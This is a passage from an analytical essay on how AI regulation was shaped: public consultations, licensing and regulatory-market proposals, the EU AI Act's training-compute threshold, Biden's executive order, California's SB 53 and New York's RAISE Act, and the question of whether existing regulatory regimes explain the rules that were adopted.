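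The final set had 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", a group that mixes private individuals and charities with trade associations and firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Of the 45 submissions read closely, 31 came from technology companies, investors or industry associations. The close reading therefore gives a much better picture of industry than of the individuals who sent most of the comments.

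None of the categories fit people who didn't want the technology at all. The researchers discarded 485 comments as off-topic, unserious or too vague, including one that said AI "has no place in the future of America". They kept another 463 that lacked a valid second worldview. Many of these described the use of creative work in training as theft, and some wanted a halt to AI development. Discarding vague comments is reasonable when collecting policy ideas, but a demand to stop is also a policy position, and a method that looks for constructive suggestions will tend to undercount it. IFP, a think tank, used AI to extract recommendations from the comments for a searchable database, which has the same problem because a flat objection may contain no recommendation.

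*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the evidence that people gave American agencies in several AI consultations. The researchers obtained 13,698 comments and kept 2,664, or 19 per cent. They excluded 10,452 as too short to contain much of substance, 8,327 of them from individuals, and also removed identical or nearly identical comments from mass campaigns. These exclusions make sense for a study of evidence, and earlier research had found that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. But because of them, readers can learn little from the study about what most commenters wanted. The study included only consultations to which an agency had responded, so it can't show what happens when officials ignore the answers.

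The same study found that the most substantive comments usually arrive as PDF attachments. Anyone who analyses only the text typed into the government's web form will miss many of the longest and most detailed proposals, which tend to come from organisations that can afford to write them.

Official summaries can be vague about how many commenters held a view. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024), for example, reports "significant plurality (if not majority)" views, which could mean that 30 or 60 per cent of commenters agreed. Even exact figures would describe only the people who chose to comment, so these records are better evidence that an idea reached officials than of how popular it was.

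### Licensing the developers of powerful models

None of NTIA's 34 questions mentioned licensing AI developers, but commenters raised it. OpenAI supported licences for future generations of the most capable models. The Center for AI Safety wanted certification before release, covering a developer's security, safety culture and technical safeguards. SaferAI wanted most of the risk assessment to happen before training, because a model could already be dangerous during training.

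Goodman also reports the objections. Engine, which represents start-ups, warned of a "regulatory moat" that would protect large companies from new competitors. The International Center for Law and Economics thought a licence requirement could delay new products and even corrections to existing ones. Goodman concluded that certifying every AI system would be impractical, and that the benefits of requiring proof before release had to be weighed against the need for new companies to enter the market.

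The competition argument is strongest against a licence for everyone who builds AI. OpenAI had proposed a much narrower licence, which would not affect a start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model. It would still affect a start-up that wanted to train a rival to OpenAI's best model, so the competition concern remains.

In the United States, the consultation's questions were about audits, but the official report still discussed licensing briefly. It recommended a milder version, in which some high-risk models and systems would need independent evaluation or certification, in certain cases before release. The reasons for choosing the milder version concerned cost and competition and had little to do with existing agencies' procedures. The inclusion of licensing suggests that the wording of a consultation does not fully determine which options are considered.

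The proposal then lost its official support and at least one prominent advocate. By March 2025, OpenAI was asking the White House to protect developers from a patchwork of state rules, as Carvão and colleagues describe. It is understandable that officials would leave out an option that its best-known supporters have stopped requesting.

Britain considered a central regulator when it compared options, but none of the white paper's questions was about licences for developers. Australia's proposed guardrails came closer to licensing, because the conformity assessment could have involved an outside body or a public authority, but the government later dropped them.

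### Government-licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets has made less progress in official documents. Their paper dates from 2023, but they released a first version in December 2019, before any of the consultations in the table and two months before the European one.

The proposal would work roughly like this for a hiring tool:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as no unjustified difference in how the tool treats men and women.
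2. Private firms apply for licences to regulate hiring tools, and each must show that its methods achieve that result.
3. The tool's maker or the employer must buy oversight from one of the licensed firms.
4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors compliance and penalises violations. It might, for instance, require automatic access to a sample of the tool's decisions.
5. The government audits the private regulators and enforces the rules on competition between them.

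Hadfield and Clark want to make up for officials' lack of technical knowledge and to keep private experts from making political choices, as they can when they write standards for the EU's AI Act. Under their scheme, elected governments would decide how much unfairness or danger to allow, and private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking compliance.

Companies could choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their bonds and could choose whichever agency gave the best rating. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits of the regulators to prevent this. Such audits are feasible when results are easy to measure, such as accidents per kilometre driven. They are harder for hiring, because equal selection rates and equal accuracy can conflict, and an official who can't judge a hiring tool may also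 struggle to judge the firm that regulates it. Clark works at Anthropic, which could choose its own regulator under the scheme. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every situation.

Parts of the idea appear in official documents. NTIA asked about certifying auditors, and Goodman's report recommends both guidelines for auditors and compulsory independent evaluation in some cases. Together, these measures would require some companies to use private evaluators. But an auditor usually checks a company against someone else's standard, whereas a private regulator would write the requirements itself and keep its licence only if those requirements produced the result the government wanted. Neither Britain's main options nor Australia's three routes included such a regulator.

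A 2025 California bill, SB 813, came closer to the original proposal. It would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits. Participation was voluntary, so the bill lacked the obligation to buy oversight that is central to the original proposal. It didn't pass that year.

In the national consultations, regulatory markets never got past the first stage, and officials gave no reason for leaving them out. Path dependence is a plausible explanation, since agencies already know how to use auditors and have little experience of licensing other regulators. Another possible explanation is that few people asked for them. Carvão and colleagues sorted comments by worldview, not by proposal, so their figures don't show how many did.

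Public ownership of AI capacity has had more success in a limited form. Goodman's report recommended that Congress establish and fund a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computing power and data. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported investment in it in 2025. A publicly owned rival to commercial chatbots would be a much larger step, and none of the five consultations offered it as an option.

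## Rules that departed from existing regimes

None of the five options that the European Commission compared in 2021 contained rules for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act adopted three years later has a chapter on them, and the strictest duties in that chapter depend mainly on how much computing was used to train a model, regardless of its purpose. No earlier EU product law worked that way. American officials and legislators also wrote rules that depend on the amount of computing used in training. These rules suggest that existing regimes did not fully determine what legislators could adopt.

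### Models without a declared purpose

The high-risk duties in the 2021 proposal depended on whether a provider's declared use was on a list. Suppose the Lisbon company builds its hiring tool on another firm's language model. The other firm has declared no listed use, so it has none of these duties. The Lisbon company has all of them, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. The proposal expected suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate "as appropriate". In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) note that general-purpose models risked falling outside a framework built for products with a specific purpose.

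*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes how the Council's position changed as national governments took turns chairing it. Slovenia's presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France's presidency then extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The governments had noticed the problem before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they adopted a version of the French approach six days after the release, on 6 December 2022. They disagreed about the details, so they left them to a later act. The duties still depended on what the developer declared, because it could avoid them by excluding high-risk uses in its terms.

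Parliament was slower, which gave it time to react to ChatGPT. On 14 June 2023 it voted for separate duties on foundation models. Before anyone built a product on these models, developers would have had to test them and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, democracy and the environment, with help from independent experts.

### How the threshold entered the Act

Parliament, the Council and the Commission began negotiating the same day. By 17 October they still had no joint draft on foundation models, and the Council's Spanish presidency asked governments in a note for early views on possible compromises. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that a tiered approach seemed within reach after a meeting on 24 October. Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to all foundation models. The stricter duties would fall mainly on the leading developers,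 most of them outside Europe.

France, Germany and Italy then objected, and in a joint paper that November they asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*, they still did not support Spain's approach shortly before ambassadors met on 1 December. The start-ups Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building large models, which probably explains some of the resistance.

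The Spanish presidency's compromise text of 28 November presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training had used more than 10^26 operations. A second test was whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model. The deal of 8 December lowered the training threshold to 10^25 and made the number of business users one of several factors for the Commission to consider. The November text had also required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it, whereas the final chapter requires this only of providers of models with systemic risk, the group that the threshold is meant to identify. The negotiators had therefore put more models in the top tier and reduced the duties for those below it. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) called the minimum duties "extremely toothless" the day after the deal, and warned that even models trained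 with 10^24 operations posed safety and cybersecurity risks.

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the law counts all the steps in training. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they reach the EU's figure in

10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. The same chips would need ten times as long to reach 10^26.

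Kutterer traces the idea of regulating by computing power to a research centre on AI governance, and cites a July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 as an example of "one simple approach". Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-wrote that paper, so the idea came partly from industry. Advocacy groups also argued for thresholds during the negotiations. In *AI Act Trilogue*, for instance, RCG proposed that a benchmarking authority define one. Negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26. The Commission published no new impact assessment comparing these figures with a different kind of trigger, so the threshold became law without appearing on an official list of options.

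### What the threshold measures

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why legislators resort to computing power as a criterion. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and rank job applicants, and these uses raise different concerns. A rule for the model itself can be based on little except technical properties, which are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm. They consider this departure from the older sector regimes partly a mistake, and would rather regulate uses and their effects, which is closer to what those regimes do.

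Measurements of training compute are also uncertain because most well-known commercial developers don't publish their figures, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25 operations and Google's Gemini 1.5 at 5 × 10^25, both above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below 10^26. The choice between the two thresholds therefore decided whether the chapter's strictest duties applied to the leading models of the time or to none of them.

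A fixed threshold also covers more models as developers use more computing power. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 by April 2025, and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Act already lets the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a provider whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

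### The American rules

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations before the EU settled on its own. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the White House relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to report training runs above the threshold to the Commerce Department, along with their security measures and the results of safety tests. The order also covered very large computing clusters and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

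Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that the EU's threshold, unlike the order's general one, was immediately relevant. By July 2024 one model available in the EU had officially crossed it, and outsiders believed several others had. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, counted towards its threshold. Fine-tuning probably does count towards the EU's. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department finalised its detailed reporting rule.

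California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from technology companies, then asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, drawing on the history of industries such as tobacco and energy. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows much of that advice and requires no outside audits.

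The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's.

| | EU chapter | Executive order | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
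|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations, as a presumption of systemic risk | 10^26 | 10^26; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Main duties above the threshold | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Report training, security and test results to the government | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework |
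| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | No specific duty | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the order itself | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Due to start in January 2027 |

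None of these rules would have helped the tenant who got wrong answers about a debt, a lease and chest pain. SB 53, for example, covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

### Old parts in new rules

All four rules are new in that they regulate a model with no fixed use. Counting the operations used to train the model is also new, but American export controls have long classified computers by how many operations they can perform per second. The Commerce Department administers those controls, and it also received the reports under Biden's order. That history may have made a computing threshold seem less strange in Washington than elsewhere.

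Much of the rest of the EU chapter can be traced to existing regimes. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares its two tiers with the Digital Services Act, which puts basic duties on all online platforms and heavier ones on the largest. A provider's right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large technology companies. The term "systemic risk" was used earlier in financial regulation. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a non-compliant model, as authorities can under product safety law.

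Incident reporting is common in aviation, cybersecurity and data protection, and AI laws have borrowed from it selectively. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline matches the GDPR's deadline for data breaches. It also matches the one for cyber incidents at banks and insurers set by the state's Department of Financial Services, which will host the new AI office. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. Airlines learn a great deal from near misses, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires developers to report them, according to a comparison cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

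California already protected employees who reported violations of the law. SB 53 extends that protection to certain safety staff who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. This is a modest extension of employment law, but it is useful when few laws address such risks.

SB 53 departs further from product law, which usually applies once a product is sold. It requires large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

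Even the RAISE Act contained an old definition of AI. Wang and colleagues point out that the legislature's version defined AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which suits a credit-scoring system, although the provisions on model theft were clearly aimed at generative AI.

### China and the twenty jurisdictions

China's rules on algorithms grew out of its control of online content. Since March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices that content, has required recommendation services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public to file details of their algorithms. The agency had already used this test for online platforms in 2018. Interim measures that it issued with other ministries, in effect since August 2023, extended the filing and a related security assessment to generative AI services that met the same test. The measures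 also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and exempt models not offered to the public in China.

Under a 2024 Chinese technical document, providers should check a chatbot's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers should be acceptable. Chinese officials are therefore more likely than European product inspectors to care what a chatbot writes, but the test concentrates on prohibited content, so a wrong answer about a lease could easily pass.

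The 2022 rules also required delivery platforms to protect couriers' pay, rest and working hours when algorithms assign their orders. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) links this requirement to a magazine investigation of the dangerous schedules set by delivery apps. A content regulator could evidently write a labour rule when public anger was strong enough.

Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, India, Brazil and South Korea, that host no developer of the most capable models. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals relevant to general-purpose AI. Ten jurisdictions accounted for all 25 that governed a single sector, while the other ten relied entirely on instruments about AI in general. Of the 97 sectoral provisions, 21 concerned financial services, more than any other sector.

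That quarter probably understates how much these governments borrowed, because the classification is by subject matter. The AI Act, for example, counts as a general AI law, although its high-risk rules come from product safety law. The count also leaves out laws that cover AI without addressing anything specific to general-purpose models. Of the 144 public bodies with a role in the instruments examined, nearly four in five existed before they took on that role.

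Reporting channels reused for AI usually keep their old triggers, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported to anyone. South Korea is the clearest example. Its general AI law has a threshold of 10^26 operations and two further conditions, but creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The country's only reporting provision is voluntary guidance for financial companies, which report through their existing channel. Officials can adapt an old channel, as Israel's anti-money-laundering authority did when it told the organisations that report to it to include suspicions involving deepfakes.

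Jurisdictions with different existing regimes have adopted different AI rules, but this is weak evidence that the regimes caused the difference. China's leaders may have given AI to a content regulator because content worried them most, in which case that political concern explains both the choice of regulator and the rules. The twenty jurisdictions are not a random sample, and Schwab and colleagues offer the influence of older institutions only as a hypothesis. There is also some evidence against that hypothesis. The EU, South Korea and California started from different bodies of law and all adopted computing thresholds, which suggests that they copied one another or that the new problem left them few other triggers for regulation.

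### Interests, powers, ideology and fit

Ronit Justo-Hanani's *The Politics of Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Governance Reform in the European Union* (2022) is the main rival account of the EU's choices. It traces the reform from 2017 and attributes both the reform and its incremental approach to a combination of global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure and the preferences of domestic actors.

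Interests explain some features of the general-purpose chapter better than path dependence does. Governments with domestic model developers resisted it, and the final deal put the heaviest duties mainly on foreign companies. But lobbying by those foreign companies can't easily explain why negotiators cut the threshold from a figure that no known model had reached to one that several had. Interests also don't explain why the new duties used the tiers of platform law and the remedies of product law. Justo-Hanani's account overlaps with path dependence because it includes institutional structure as one of three drivers. The account also predates ChatGPT, so it can't be tested directly on negotiations that took place a year later.

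Lobbying probably explains much of the difference between California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and between the two versions of New York's RAISE Act. In both states, most of the surviving duties on companies concerned disclosure, and the stricter ones were dropped after industry objected.

Limits on the president's legal powers best explain the form of Biden's order. He could demand information under an existing statute but could not create a licensing system for AI without Congress. Legal limits do not explain why the Commission left general-purpose models out of its 2021 proposal, since the EU later regulated them in the same Act under the same internal market power.

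The influence of ideology is clearest in the order's revocation on the first day of a new administration. Ideology explains less in California, where the same governor vetoed one bill and signed the other.

The case that a rule fits AI well is most convincing for individual tools. California's experts compared several industries before recommending incident reporting and whistleblower protection. There is no official comparison of the EU's computing threshold with alternatives, so its fit remains an assumption.

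The table applies the same explanations to the main cases from other regimes.

| Case | Explanation with the best support | What path dependence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Product template in the AI Act | Path dependence, alongside limits on EU powers | Drafters had a default and needed a reason to abandon it |
| California's narrower privacy rules | Lobbying | Other privacy laws supplied an accepted narrower trigger |
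| Repeal of Colorado's 2024 AI law | Ideology, especially worry about overregulation | The state's privacy act shaped the replacement |
| Generative AI left out of US guidance on bank models | A preference for lighter supervision, and poor fit | Examiners soon returned to the old method |
| End of the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot | Limits on legal powers | Those limits came from the existing device law |
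| American bans on outside ownership of law firms | Path dependence, or protection of lawyers' income | An old rule blocks an option that works in England |
| Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive | Ideology and lobbying | Governments were reluctant to give up their own liability law |

In most of these cases, path dependence explains the form of a rule better than its strictness. Officials who wanted lighter rules usually found them in an existing regime, but the same regimes also contained stricter tools, such as outside assessment in product law and full approval in device law.

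### When departure happens

The visible shock in Europe was ChatGPT. Governments had been extending old duties to general-purpose systems before its release, and afterward the European Parliament wrote rules for the model itself. But a shock isn't enough to produce a new regime, since American bank supervisors and the FDA saw the same chatbots and created nothing comparable.

A technology that doesn't fit the old definition also seems to help push regulators away from an existing regime, although they can just as easily respond by excluding the technology. Slovenia's presidency of the EU Council excluded general-purpose AI in 2021, and American bank supervisors excluded generative AI in 2026.

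A new institution seems to be more a result of departing from existing regimes than a cause of it. The Spanish presidency proposed the AI Office because the new rules would need central enforcement, while leaving the "well-functioning market surveillance system" in place for other AI. California departed from existing regimes without creating a new regulator.

Two further conditions may matter as much. Someone had already worked out a computing threshold that negotiators could adopt in a few weeks, and the EU had an unfinished bill to put it in. The FDA could not have done the same without Congress. These cases are few, and most were examined because a departure occurred, so they can't show how often the same conditions produce nothing new.
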